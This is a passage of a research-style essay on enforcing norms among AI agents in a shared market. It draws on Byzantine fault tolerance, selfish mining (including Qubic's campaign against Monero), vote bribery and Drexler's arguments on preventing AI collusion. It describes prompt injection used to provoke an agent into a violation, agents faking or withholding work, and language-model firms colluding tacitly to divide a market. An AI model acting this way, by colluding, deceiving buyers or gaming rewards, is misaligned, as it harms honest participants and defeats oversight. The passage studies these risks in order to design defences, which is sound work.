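Budish and colleagues give a working design for the two-thirds limit in the last row. It adds a third stage of voting to a standard protocol so that proof of a violation spreads quickly. The honest participants then use a variant of Dolev and Strong's procedure to agree on the balances after confiscation. That procedure doesn't need an honest majority, so they can punish attackers who would win a vote. In the earlier example, defectors held $3,000 of the $5,100 in deposits, or 59%. The honest agents could still confiscate the deposits of any defectors that signed conflicting messages.

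The agents would need a maximum communication delay that holds even in an emergency. Budish and colleagues suggest days or weeks, which leaves time to communicate outside the network. Deposits have to stay locked for at least that long, which may be unacceptable to an agent that makes a $2 sale and leaves the same afternoon.

The two-thirds limit applies to a market that must also keep running when almost a third of the stake is hostile. If a smaller hostile share is allowed to halt the market, it can use a larger quorum and punish larger coalitions.

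In a fully automatic system, a penalty takes effect only once the voters add it to the record, so a coalition that controls the record can leave its own penalty out. Chung and Liu-Zhang analysed this further weakness. A court, or a marketplace operator that holds the deposits, doesn't rely on the defendants to put a penalty into effect.

### Why silence is hard to punish

Signed messages can't prove that an agent failed to send something. Suppose agent 40 pays agent 12 for a security check and says it never arrived, while agent 12 says it delivered the check. The other agents can't tell from the messages whether agent 12 kept the money without delivering or agent 40 is lying to get a refund.

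*Vigil* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves a general form of this problem for voting networks. If a network has to allow for f defectors, it can't safely convict a node for ignoring f or fewer others, because those others might be the defectors, lying about being ignored. In the marketplace, an agent could therefore ignore 30 others without risk. The paper's system convicts a node only if more than half of all nodes accuse it. In a test where 2% of messages went missing, this rule accused 0.002% of honest nodes, while a rule that needed only f + 1 accusers accused 91.2% of them.

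Proving who stopped a network from making decisions is also harder than proving who signed two conflicting votes. In *Accountable Liveness* (2025), Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden showed that proving who stopped the network is possible only if defectors are fewer than half and the network is reliable more than half of the time. Conflicting signatures identify their signers even if all but two participants are defectors. The marketplace can avoid some disputes over missing deliveries by sending every delivery through a shared service that records it, provided both sides trust that service.

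### Which norms could an AI market prove?

Casper's rules concern the validators' own messages, so the offending messages are themselves the evidence. Most norms for AI agents concern events outside the agents' messages, so somebody has to produce evidence of those events. The table applies this distinction to some possible norms for the marketplace.

| Norm | Evidence of a breach | What it leaves open |
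|---|---|---|
| Cast one vote per case | Two conflicting signed votes | Whether it was an accident |
| Pay only approved sellers, up to a limit | Payment record and the approved list | Whether the list is sensible |
| Deliver within an hour | Timestamps from a shared delivery service | Who caused a delay |
| Use the promised model for a check | Cryptographic proof of the computation | Whether the check was any good |
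| Don't mislead customers | No mechanical proof | Almost everything |

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built a system for norms like the one on payments. The company that runs an agent promises, for example, that the agent will email only people on a certain list, and backs the promise with a deposit. Software records each action the agent takes and regularly publishes a fingerprint of the record, so that any later change to the record can be detected. A customer who suspects a violation puts up a bond and files a claim, and a verifier runs a program that compares the record with the promise. If the company doesn't produce the record within three days, the customer wins, so withholding the record is no better for the company than being found in violation.

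In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system caught a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. The figure rose to 79.8% when the agents stored permissions and sensitive actions as structured data instead of leaving them in conversation. The system reported violations in about 7% of runs that had none. The program applies its rules exactly, so these errors presumably come from rules that don't quite match the policies they represent. At that rate, if buyers challenged one job by each of the 70 honest agents, about five would wrongly lose money.

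Customers can also provoke violations. A buyer could hide an instruction in a document, trick an honest agent into emailing a stranger, and collect the payout. Hua and colleagues accept this because they think an agent should keep its promises whatever a user sends it. Their approach gives companies a reason to build agents that are harder to trick, but it also gives defectors another way to take an honest competitor's deposit. The design also depends on a trusted verifier and on companies installing the recording software correctly.

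*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a signed record doesn't prove that an action happened, only that the signer vouched for it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adds that a signed log can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. One authenticated violation is enough to disprove a claim that an agent always follows a rule, but confirming the claim requires a complete record from a source the agent doesn't control. This favours punishment, which requires proof of only one violation. But if the offence is acting without permission, the accuser must show that no permission existed, which requires a complete record of permissions.

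Agent 12's own offence is partly provable. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes proofs that a model identified in advance produced a given response to a given request. Anyone could verify these proofs on an ordinary computer, and producing one afterwards would take at least as much computation as doing the work honestly. If every check had to come with a proof, agent 12 would gain nothing by making up results. For models with public weights, *DiFR* (2025) describes a simpler spot check that repeats some of the work on a trusted copy. With 300 tokens (word fragments), this check can almost always detect whether a seller has substituted a heavily compressed version of the model.

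Neither method shows that the check was competent. A seller could run the promised model with careless instructions and still prove every step. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that agents prove an action satisfies stated conditions before anyone accepts it, which would prevent some violations instead of punishing them. But someone must also write those conditions formally, and nobody has a formal definition of a thorough security check.

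The company EigenCloud uses the word "intersubjective" for faults that observers can agree on but a program can't prove. It has participants judge these faults, with a wider community as the last resort if most of the appointed operators are corrupt. A careless security check is one of these faults, so the market must again rely on voting, with the risk that voters make the same mistakes.

A buyer can narrow the gap with the planted flaw described earlier. Before ordering the check, the buyer writes down where the flaw is and publishes a fingerprint of the note and of the code. If agent 12 signs a report that lists no flaws, the buyer reveals the note, and anyone can confirm that the flaw was there and that agent 12 missed it. A defector could use the same method against an honest seller by planting a flaw that no reasonable check would find. Sellers could protect themselves by promising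 to find only certain listed kinds of flaw, but then agent 12 could look only for those.

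## How a minority can profit by bending the rules

A seller that looks only for the listed kinds of flaw keeps every promise, so there is no offence to punish. Agents can also profit by bending rules that everyone else obeys. The best-studied case comes from Bitcoin, where researchers have calculated how large a minority must be to profit this way.

Suppose the 30 defectors now do genuine work. All 100 agents repair a large shared program at the same speed. Each fix must build on the latest version. If two versions compete, everyone adopts the one with more fixes and discards the other. Each week the program's owner divides $10,000 among the fixes in the final version. If every agent publishes each fix as soon as it is ready, the 30 defectors earn $3,000 in total. They may be able to earn more by choosing when to publish.

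Bitcoin works in much the same way. It is a digital currency with no central keeper for its record of payments, the blockchain. Computers called miners compete to add the next batch of payments, or block, by solving a puzzle that takes a huge amount of trial and error. The winner receives new bitcoins and fees. Each block refers to the one before it, so if two miners finish at about the same time, the chain splits into two branches. Miners work on the branch they heard about first until one becomes longer. Everyone then adopts the longer branch, and miners earn nothing for blocks on the other. The 2008 design relies on honest miners holding most of the computing power, because a miner with more than half could outpace the rest and control the record. For several years, most people also assumed that a miner with less than half could not earn more by breaking the rules.

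### How selfish mining works

Eyal and Sirer (2013) showed in *Majority is not Enough* that this assumption was wrong. Their strategy, selfish mining, is for a pool, a group of miners who work together and share their rewards. It has four steps.

1. The pool finds a block, keeps it secret and starts on the next one. The honest miners go on looking for a block to fill a place that the pool has already filled.
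2. If the pool finds another block before the honest miners find any, it has a lead of two. It goes on mining in secret, and as long as its lead is more than two, it releases one block for each block the honest miners find.
3. When the honest miners come within one block of the pool, the pool publishes everything it has. Its branch is longer by one, so everyone switches to it, and the honest miners lose the blocks they had added to their own branch.
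4. If the honest miners find a block while the pool has only one hidden, the pool publishes that block at once. The two branches are now equally long, and whoever finds the next block decides which one wins.

The pool risks losing a block only in a tie. The outcome of the tie depends on α, the pool's share of all computing power, and γ, the share of the honest miners' power that builds on the pool's block in a tie. If α is 30% and γ is 0, the pool loses a newly hidden block whenever the honest miners find the next two, which happens 49% of the time. If γ is 0.5, the risk falls to about 25%, because half of the honest miners' power helps the pool in a tie.

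Both sides waste work, but the honest miners waste more. Suppose a pool has 40% of the computing power and γ is 0. Out of every 1,000 blocks, the pool finds 400 and the honest miners find 600. Under Eyal and Sirer's model, about 341 of the pool's blocks and 364 of the honest miners' blocks end up in the final chain. The pool loses 15% of its blocks and the honest miners lose 39%, so the pool ends up with 48% of the blocks in the chain.

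The general formula for the pool's share of the rewards is

R = [α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)]

The table gives this share for several pool sizes. The last row gives the pool size above which selfish mining is profitable, (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ).

| Pool's share of computing power | Share of rewards, γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6% | 7.2% | 10.9% |
| 20% | 13.0% | 18.2% | 23.5% |
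| 30% | 27.3% | 32.7% | 38.1% |
| 40% | 48.4% | 52.6% | 56.7% |
| Size needed to profit | 33.3% | 25% | None |

The 30 defectors can therefore gain or lose by withholding fixes. If half of the honest agents build on the defectors' version in a tie, the defectors earn about $3,270 a week, and the honest agents earn $270 less than before. If none do, the defectors earn only about $2,730. They break even when a quarter of the honest agents build on their version.

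A pool can raise γ without buying more computing power. Eyal and Sirer describe a pool that plants many listening nodes across the network. When these nodes detect a rival block, they immediately send out the pool's block instead, so it reaches most miners first. Eyal and Sirer thought this could push γ close to 1, letting a pool of any size profit. They proposed that miners who see two equally long branches choose between them at random, which would fix γ at 0.5 and raise the threshold to 25%.

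The repair was slightly weaker than they had hoped. Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015), in *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*, searched by computer for the most profitable strategy and found that the threshold is 23.2% under the random rule. Under the old rule, a pool could force a tie only if it already had a block ready when its rivals published theirs. Under the random rule, a pool that has fallen behind can catch up later and still attract half of the honest miners. The best strategy also lowers the threshold at γ = 0, from 33.3% to about 32.9%. In their model with network delays, there is no threshold, because even a small miner does better by breaking the rules in a few rare situations.

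### Why other miners would join

A minority that earns more than its share may grow into a majority. When a pool has 40% of the computing power and γ = 0, an honest miner with 1% earns about 0.86% of the rewards. If it joined the pool, it would earn about 1.21%, or 40% more. Eyal and Sirer concluded that miners who care only about revenue would join, and that the pool would grow until it had a majority. It could then ignore everyone else's blocks and collect all the rewards.

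This also requires the existing members to welcome newcomers. To prove that they would, Eyal and Sirer showed that the pool's total revenue grows faster than its size. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2018), in *On profitability of selfish mining*, found a gap in this proof, because a member cares about its own part of the revenue, which could shrink even while the total grows quickly. They then proved that each member's revenue does rise. With γ at 0, a member earns 1.05% of the rewards for each 1% of computing power it contributes to a pool with 35% of the total power, 1.21% in a pool with 40%, and 1.45% in a pool with 45%.

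Eyal and Sirer accept that some miners would refuse to join a selfish pool however much they could earn, out of fairness or because they want the currency to survive. If such miners held more than two thirds of the computing power, a poorly connected pool could never reach the threshold, but Eyal and Sirer guess that they hold much less. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco argue that miners can't choose the selfish pool for its higher revenue unless they know about it, and by then the whole network would know too and would probably respond.

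The joining argument also assumes a single selfish pool that everyone else either joins or opposes. *SquirRL* (2019) studied miners' strategies using deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. It found that when several miners are selfish, the strategy that is best against honest miners is no longer an equilibrium, meaning that at least one of them would gain by changing it.

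### The profit comes late

In the 40% example, the pool loses money at first, because only 341 of its blocks survive instead of 400. It profits only after Bitcoin makes the puzzle easier. Every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, the software adjusts the difficulty to keep blocks ten minutes apart on average. It counts only the blocks in the final chain, so wasted work lowers the difficulty just as a loss of computing power would. After the adjustment, the effort that used to yield 341 surviving blocks yields about 484.

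Grunspan and Pérez-Marco proved that no strategy does better than honest mining before the difficulty adjusts. They therefore call selfish mining an attack on the difficulty rule. By their formula, a 40% pool with γ at 0 needs about five weeks to make up its early losses, and a 30% pool with γ at 0.5 needs about six and a half. The pool can't avoid the wait by alternating between selfish and honest periods. *Profit lag and alternate network mining* (2020) explains that an honest period brings a quick profit, but the difficulty then rises again and the pool falls back behind. The alternating strategy stays ahead only after several adjustments.

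A patient pool could treat the early loss as an investment. It could also shorten the wait for a profit by paying honest miners to choose its branch when two branches are equally long. *Mining Power Destruction Attacks in the Presence of Petty-Compliant Mining Pools* (2025) considers miners that follow the rules but settle such ties by choosing the branch that leaves them more in fees. With small payments to these miners, a pool with 29% of the computing power turns a profit a couple of weeks after starting the attack.

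Doger and Ulukus (2025), in *Incentive Attacks in BTC*, studied a related attack. Members of a mining pool submit partial solutions to prove that they are working, and the manager pays them accordingly. An attacker joins someone else's pool, submits partial solutions and withholds the complete ones that would earn the pool money. In the version that Doger and Ulukus analysed, the attacker also shifts its computing power after finding a solution to withhold. This can often be profitable from the start, especially against small pools. The attack closely resembles what agent 12 did with its security checks, since the attacker supplies evidence of work but withholds the result.

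Grunspan and Pérez-Marco propose that miners report discarded blocks and that the difficulty rule count them, so that wasted work no longer makes the puzzle easier. They calculate that selfish mining would then never be profitable. Doger and Ulukus doubt this, because the calculation assumes that honest miners stay. Selfish mining cuts honest miners' revenue, and some may switch off their machines once they make a loss. The difficulty would then fall anyway, and the selfish pool would face fewer competitors.

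### Would anyone notice?

Selfish mining leaves traces. *Majority is not Needed* (2023) notes that Bitcoin miners normally discard about 1% of blocks, and that a selfish pool sharply raises this share. In the 40% example, the share would be about 30%. Since the pool needs weeks to make a profit, the other miners have time to react.

Honest miners would still have to work out who was withholding blocks. A miner can use a new address for every block, and a block that arrives late may simply have travelled over a slow connection. *Undetectable Selfish Mining* (Bahrani and Weinberg, 2023) shows that a pool can choose which blocks to hide so that the pattern of discarded blocks exactly matches that of an honest network with longer delays. Observers would see more discarded blocks than before but couldn't tell whether a cheat or a slower network was the cause. The strategy still pays for any pool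 with at least 38.2% of the computing power. The result covers only which blocks miners discard, so records of when each block arrived might still expose the pool.

Detection matters partly because it could hurt the currency. The pool receives its profit in bitcoins, which may lose more value than the pool has gained if the public learns of the attack. Bahrani and Weinberg considered this perhaps the best explanation for why nobody had found selfish mining in practice by 2023, even though one Bitcoin pool held more than a third of the computing power at the time. A pool that nobody can detect avoids this loss. A pool could also bet on a fall in the price, though it can't be sure how the market will react.

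Bahrani and Weinberg list other explanations too. The extra profit is small compared with what miners can gain by running their machines better. A pool open to the public would also struggle to keep the scheme secret, because it has to tell its members which hidden block to build on. Members who disapproved could leave and take their computing power with them. This last explanation doesn't apply to a large company that owns all its machines.

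### Qubic's campaign against Monero

In August 2025, a blockchain network called Qubic announced that it was doing this to Monero, a smaller currency designed for privacy. It called the campaign a "51% takeover". Monero uses the same kind of mining as Bitcoin, but its blocks don't reveal who mined them. In *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, Lee and Kim (2025) reconstructed what happened from network records, data that Monero users had collected, and keys that Qubic released each week to show which blocks it had mined.

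Qubic never held a lasting majority. Its share of blocks averaged 23.4% from August to mid-October, and although it passed 50% in a few individual hours, it never reached 51% over a whole day. The Defiant's *Monero faces network reorg, community split over Qubic role* reports that Ricardo Spagni, a well-known Monero developer, made the same point during the campaign. He argued that a miner with a real majority would keep going, take the rewards and drive everyone else out.

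Lee and Kim identified ten periods in which Qubic was probably mining selfishly. Its average share of computing power in those periods was 28.3%, and γ was close to 0 because its blocks usually reached other miners after the competing ones. The threshold was therefore about a third, and Eyal and Sirer's formula predicts that Qubic would get 24.6% of the blocks in the final chain. It got 25.8%, slightly more than predicted but less than the 28.3% expected from honest mining.

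Exceeding the threshold did not guarantee a profit either. Qubic had more than a third of the computing power in five of the ten periods, but clearly profited in only two. In the worst period, it had 38% of the computing power and got 28% of the blocks. Some of its blocks in that period competed with each other, probably because its machines were badly coordinated.

Monero adjusts its difficulty continuously, so a selfish miner doesn't have to wait weeks for mining to become easier. Lee and Kim estimate that the lower difficulty earned Qubic about 462 extra blocks between the selfish periods, which was not enough to cover its losses. Over the ten periods and the gaps after them, Qubic earned 11,045 blocks, 4% fewer than the 11,505 it could have expected from honest mining.

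Miners had nevertheless joined Qubic in large numbers. According to Rekt News' *Hashrate Heist or Hype?*, Qubic sold the Monero it mined, used half the proceeds to buy and destroy its own tokens, and paid the other half to miners as a bonus. Over several months, its share of Monero's computing power rose from under 2% to over 27%. This supports Eyal and Sirer's claim that miners move to whoever pays more. But selfish mining lost money, so it can't have paid for the bonuses. The case suggests that a group willing to subsidise its members can grow towards the threshold before it earns anything from bending the rules.

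The campaign also harmed people who weren't mining. On 14 September, Qubic released a hidden chain that replaced 18 blocks of Monero's record and cancelled 117 transactions, according to ForkLog (2025). It is less clear what Qubic gained. Monero, the rival currency an attacker might want to damage, ended the study period only 1% below its starting price, while Qubic's own token lost 43%. Lee and Kim suggest that Qubic may have benefited from the publicity.

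Monero's users knew Qubic was attacking them because it had announced the attack, but they had no good way to punish it. Monero has no procedure for expelling a miner, and its privacy makes it hard to refuse one miner's blocks as they arrive. Some users monitored Qubic's network, reconstructed its hidden blocks and tried to publish them early, which would have ended its lead. Qubic responded by encrypting its messages and then by leaving transactions out of the data it shared, so that outsiders couldn't complete the blocks in time. Lee and Kim could not establish whether the early publications had any effect.

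### Where AI agents could be exploited in the same way

Selfish mining works because honest miners follow a flawed rule. They abandon their own work whenever a longer branch appears, and the pool can count on this. In the shared program, the 70 honest agents discard good fixes for the same reason. Following the rule more strictly wouldn't protect them. The penalties described so far wouldn't either, because the 30 defectors sign no conflicting messages and sell no fake work, and nobody can prove that they held back a finished fix. Language-model agents also have an even better excuse for publishing late than miners do, since the time they need for a task varies so much.

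The flaw in the example is that the owner divides a fixed pot according to each agent's share of the accepted fixes. Suppose the agents write 1,000 fixes a week, γ is 0.5 and the pot is $10,000. If the 30 defectors withhold fixes, about 258 of theirs and 531 of the others' end up in the final version. The defectors then have 32.7% of the accepted fixes and earn about $3,270, compared with $3,000 if they had withheld nothing. If the owner instead paid $10 for each accepted fix, withholding would reduce their earnings from $3,000 to $2,580. Any scheme that rewards agents for their rank or their share of the total, such as a leaderboard or a prize for the best seller, gives them a similar reason to waste other agents' work.

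Agents may find these flaws without anyone pointing them out. *SquirRL*'s learning program found the best selfish mining strategy by itself. Its designers built it to look for attacks, but an agent trained only to maximise its income would have the same incentive to look for them.

However, the exact thresholds don't carry over to most markets for AI agents. They depend on puzzle solutions being worthless outside the winning chain, but the owner of a program could merge useful fixes from both versions and pay for all of them. The owner could also change the payment rule quickly. Bitcoin has no such owner, so a pool's opponents must persuade thousands of independent miners to adopt new software. A market without an operator would have the same difficulty.

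Eyal and Sirer also treat the pool as one agent with a central coordinator. If a single agent among the 100 withheld its fixes while the other 99 published theirs, it would earn only about half its fair share, even with γ at 0.5. The 30 defectors profit only if they share their hidden fixes with one another, so one honest agent among them could publish everything. Eyal and Sirer considered this defence but thought a pool could defeat it by showing different hidden blocks to different members and expelling whoever leaked.

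## When defectors coordinate

The 30 defectors that withheld fixes had to share their hidden work with one another, so they were already a coalition. This coordination doesn't weaken the Byzantine thresholds, because the proofs already allow all the faulty agents to act as if one owner ran them. The limit for 100 agents is still 33. But the proofs also assume that the other 67 follow the procedure even when a defector offers them money to stop.

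Game theory drops that assumption and treats every agent as self-interested. *Rational Secret Sharing Revisited* points out that neither approach is strictly stronger. Cryptographic protocols withstand any malicious behaviour as long as some share of the participants follow the rules exactly. Game-theoretic protocols need no honest participants, but they only withstand behaviour that benefits whoever engages in it. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern explains in *Computer Science and Game Theory* that engineers left payoffs out because it is hard to say what a malicious agent wants. It may be trying to delay a decision or to cause disagreement, so they preferred guarantees that hold whatever its goal is.

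Suppose now that the 70 well-behaved agents follow the norm only while it pays, and that the 30 defectors can make them offers.

### Equilibria that survive a coalition

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing its own behaviour while the others keep to theirs, but several agents may still do better by changing together. For example, a market where nobody boycotts agent 12 is a Nash equilibrium, because a lone boycotter loses $1 a month. But if 34 agents start boycotting together, agent 12 stops cheating and each of the 34 boycotters gains $4.

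*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) extended the definition to groups. An equilibrium is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k agents can make any of its members better off by changing its behaviour. If we count only coalitions among the 70, the market without a boycott is 33-resilient but not 34-resilient. Resilience can therefore protect a bad arrangement as well as a good one. The definition is strict, because an equilibrium fails the test if even one coalition member can gain, including when the other members lose. Abraham and colleagues chose this because one member may have hijacked the others, or may be able to threaten or pay them.

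Some agents, such as faulty programs or saboteurs, may have aims nobody can predict. An equilibrium is t-immune if up to t agents can do anything they like without making the rest worse off. It is (k,t)-robust if, in addition, no coalition of up to k other agents gains by deviating, whatever those t agents do.

A year earlier, Amitanand Aiyer and colleagues had proposed a similar mixture called the BAR model. It contains Byzantine participants, altruistic ones that follow the protocol even when it is against their interest, and rational ones that follow it only when they benefit. People who make the majority argument usually count both the altruistic and the rational participants as honest, but only the altruistic ones are sure to stay honest when someone offers them a reward for defecting.

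### The bounds for 100 agents

Suppose the marketplace has a trusted operator that hears each agent's evidence in private and tells each agent what to do, and that obeying it is a (k,t)-robust equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues found conditions under which the agents can get the same result without the operator, just by sending one another messages. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) then proved that these conditions, with some revisions, are the best possible in general. The table applies the 2007 figures to a market of n = 100 agents. Each number is the size of the largest coalition of self-interested agents that the market can withstand.

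| What the agents have | Condition | No unpredictable agents (t = 0) | t = 10 | t = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages | n > 3k + 3t | 33 | 23 | 3 |
| Private messages, known payoffs and a punishment threat | n > 2k + 3t | 49 | 34 | 4 |
| A channel that everyone hears alike | n > 2k + 2t | 49 | 39 | 19 |
| Cryptography | n > k + 3t | 99 | 69 | 9 |
| Cryptography and a trusted directory of keys | n > k + t | 99 | 89 | 69 |

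The guarantee in the last three rows is slightly weaker, because an agent may gain a tiny amount by deviating. The 2006 paper gave n > 2k + 2t for cryptography, and n > k + 2t for cryptography with a punishment threat. The later figures differ because they depend on whether agents have a trusted directory of one another's keys.

When k is zero, the condition in the top row becomes n > 3t, the familiar Byzantine limit. The right-hand column shows how much harder the problem gets when other agents may conspire too. If the 30 defectors can do anything and the agents have only private messages, the guarantee holds if three of the other 70 conspire, but not if four do. Knowing what the defectors want helps a great deal. If they only want money, they count towards k, and the top row allows a coalition of all 30 and three more.

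The punishment threat in the second row is a plan that leaves every agent worse off than cooperation would, such as closing the market for a week. It has to work even if k + t agents refuse to take part. An earlier version by the economist Elchanan Ben-Porath required the punishment itself to be an equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues don't require this, so nobody may want to carry out their threat, which is the second-order free-rider problem again.

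The results in the table assume that the norm resists coalitions when a trusted operator is in charge, and show only when the agents can do without that operator. They also assume that communication is synchronised and that every agent moves once, at the same time. Beyond the limits, some games fail, but not necessarily all.

In one construction from the 2006 paper, a group of 100 agents can make betrayal unprofitable even for a coalition of 99. Suppose each agent holds one piece of the password to a file of fraud evidence, and opening the file takes all 100 pieces. Reading the file is worth $10 to an agent if everyone reads it and $30 if no one else does. If all the agents are due to reveal their pieces at once, an agent can withhold its piece, collect the other 99 and read the file alone.

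The remedy is to play several rounds, most of them fake. In each round, a trusted program deals out fresh pieces. They encode the real password with probability α and nothing otherwise, and nobody can tell which until all the pieces are together. If any piece is missing, everyone stops for good. An agent that holds back its piece gets $30 with probability α and nothing otherwise. When α is one quarter, cheating yields $7.50 on average and cooperating yields $10, and the group opens the file after four rounds on average. A coalition of 99 faces the same gamble, because it lacks the last piece. The agents can replace the trusted program with a joint computation.

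The scheme relies on every agent wanting to read the file, because any one agent can keep it shut by withholding its piece. The market can't use the same method for verdicts either, because a vote doesn't need every agent to take part.

### A bribe that costs nothing

Defectors who are short of votes can try to buy them. In *The P + epsilon Attack*, Buterin (2015) describes a bribe, devised by Andrew Miller, that the briber may never have to pay. It targets voting schemes that pay people for agreeing with the majority. These schemes rely on everyone expecting everyone else to tell the truth, which makes telling the truth the safest way to get paid.

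Suppose the 100 agents vote on whether agent 12 faked a security check, which it did. Each voter that sides with the winning verdict earns $1, and the others earn nothing. Agent 12 then makes a binding promise that if the voters convict it, it will pay $1.01 to each one that voted to clear it. If they clear it, it will pay nothing.

| A voter's choice | The market convicts | The market clears |
|---|---|---|
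| Vote to convict | $1 | $0 |
| Vote to clear, without the bribe | $0 | $1 |
| Vote to clear, with the bribe | $1.01 | $1 |

With the bribe on offer, voting to clear pays more whatever the others do. If all the voters choose the higher payout, they clear agent 12, and it owes nothing. The promise works even on a voter that is certain the plot will fail, because agent 12 pays that voter if it does. In the worst case, 49 agents take the bribe and the other 51 convict, so agent 12 needs only $49.49 available, less than half of the $100 a month it makes by cheating.

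The attack works only if voters believe the promise of payment. Buterin suggests backing it with an automatic contract, a trusted escrow service or the briber's own reputation. Agent 12 must also be able to see how each agent voted, so the bribe would be much harder to offer if nobody could prove how an agent voted. Finally, enough voters must care mainly about the money. If 51 agents vote on the evidence whatever the pay, agent 12 loses and has to pay everyone that took the bribe. But its 30 allies will vote to clear it anyway, so only 20 of the 70 others have to be willing to vote for money.

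Buterin considers several countermeasures:

- **Let the next vote decide who gets paid for this one.** The attacker would then have to corrupt every later vote too. But if it openly buys one vote in the distant future, at full price, voters in all the earlier rounds have a reason to go along.
- **Make voters risk a deposit.** In a proposal by Paul Sztorc, voters on the losing side forfeit more when the vote is closer, up to the whole deposit. If each agent has deposited $100, agent 12 must promise over $101 per vote. A narrow defeat would then cost agent 12 and its allies nearly $5,000, but a successful bribe would still cost nothing.
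- **Agree to take the briber's money.** The voters could arrange for 55 of them to convict and 45 to vote for clearing, so that agent 12 loses and owes $45.45. The trouble is that each of the 55 earns a cent more by switching, and if enough of them switch, agent 12 goes free.

*Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* describes another fix, paying voters in a token that would probably lose value if people learned the vote was corrupt. The paper also suggests that even the basic scheme may be somewhat resistant to bribery.

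Buterin notes that the same bribe should work on Bitcoin miners, who earn their reward only if the branch they build on wins. He suggests that Bitcoin has survived because enough miners may be altruistic to make attackers doubt they would succeed. This is encouraging for the majority argument, but it means the protection comes from honest miners rather than from the payments. In *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015), Buterin adds that such systems resist attackers only up to a certain size. Beyond that size, an attack costs nothing and the other miners have a reason to help.

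Newman argues in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* that bribery also gets cheaper as power spreads among more independent agents. Suppose clearing agent 12 will cost each of the 70 other agents $10. One company that owned all 70 would want at least $700 to throw the vote. A separately owned agent that sells its vote loses only its own $10, and only if that vote decides the outcome. If it thinks the chance of that is 5%, it should sell for anything over 50 cents. Agent 12 could then buy outright the 20 votes it needs for little more than $10.

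Software can now run such markets. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents working contracts that pay Ethereum's validators to vote for a rival version of the record, to bias the network's random numbers, or to leave. In its analysis, the best bribe for leaving is 9.23 ether per validator, about $34,000 at the time. Paying agents to leave would work in the marketplace too. If ten of the 70 honest agents accept, the 30 defectors make up a third of the remaining 90, and the Byzantine guarantee fails even though no agent has voted dishonestly.

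### Can designers keep AI systems from colluding?

Collusion has weak points, since conspirators have to find one another, agree on a plan and trust everyone to keep to it. The engineer Eric Drexler argues that designers can exploit these weak points even when the AI systems are far more capable than people. He made this case in a 2019 report and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* in 2025. The table lists his conditions and shows how an open marketplace of agents would compare.

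| | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Open marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Few | Many | Many |
| If some refuse to join | The plan still works | The plan fails | It usually still works |
| Histories and goals | Similar | Different or opposed | Often copies of a few models |
| Communication | Free | A few controlled channels | Free |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible | One-off and hard to observe | Repeated and often visible |
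| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared | Largely shared |

Drexler describes an organisation where some AI systems compete to propose plans, others compete to find faults in them, and people choose among the plans. Any one critic could expose a deception. Each system answers its question with no memory of earlier questions and can send messages only where the designers allow. Drexler thinks organisations would want most of these features anyway, because they improve the answers.

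The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that any of this would hold. If 20 systems much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, he expects them to find a way to do so, perhaps one that the designers never considered. Each could work out how the others are likely to reason, and cooperate if it expects enough cooperation in return. Their goals wouldn't have to be similar, because two systems can both gain from a deal unless they want exactly opposite things. People would be left out because they can't predict such systems well enough to take part.

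Drexler replies that he claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so finding one that fails doesn't refute him. To dismiss the whole approach, he says, critics would need something like a theorem that capable systems always collude. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a formal proof. He accepts that fairly weak systems might fail to cooperate, but asks what they could do to stop much stronger ones that arrive six months later. Drexler answers that they could help people design and build defences before the stronger ones arrive. Yudkowsky also sees a danger in having AI systems hunt for one another's deceptions, because it requires them to think about deception.

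Drexler says his argument doesn't assume any limit on intelligence, so the disagreement is about whether very capable AI has to take the form of agents with lasting goals that can predict one another. If it does, restricting messages between them may achieve little, because each agent can infer what the others will do. If people can get the same capability from services that answer one question and stop, nothing in the system has a long-term stake in a conspiracy. Agents in a marketplace already have goals, memories and trading partners, so Drexler's argument applies much less well to them than to the organisation he describes.

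A market could still borrow from Drexler's list by rewarding informers. Suppose the 30 defectors coordinate through signed messages, and the market pays any defector that hands them over, using the deposits of the other 29. If each defector has an independent 5% chance of informing, the conspiracy has a 21% chance of staying secret. If all 30 are copies of one model and always make the same choice, the chance is 95%. Drexler accepts that copies might collude, and says that for some purposes designers should treat several copies as a single source.

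### Language models in a shared market

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that simple learning programs could settle on high prices without communicating. Experiments have since begun to show how readily today's models collude. Pierucci and colleagues tested language models in a simulated market and compared their "governance graph" of public rules and sanctions with a written ban on collusion.

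They built on a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which two firms sell the same two products. In each round, the firms choose how much of each product to make, and the price falls as total output rises. Each firm can make one of the products for $40 a unit and the other for $50. If the firms compete, both sell both products, but they can instead divide the market, each leaving one product to the other. The models running the firms did this in all ten runs with these costs, although nobody had told them to and they couldn't message each other. They could see past quantities, prices and profits, and could keep notes.

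Pierucci and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. They ran 90 markets under each of three regimes. The first had no rules about collusion, the second put a written ban in each firm's instructions, and the third used a program that monitored the market and penalised firms that appeared to be colluding. They measured how far the firms had divided the market, compared with what competing firms would do, on a scale from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe).

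| | No rules | Written ban | Public rules with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
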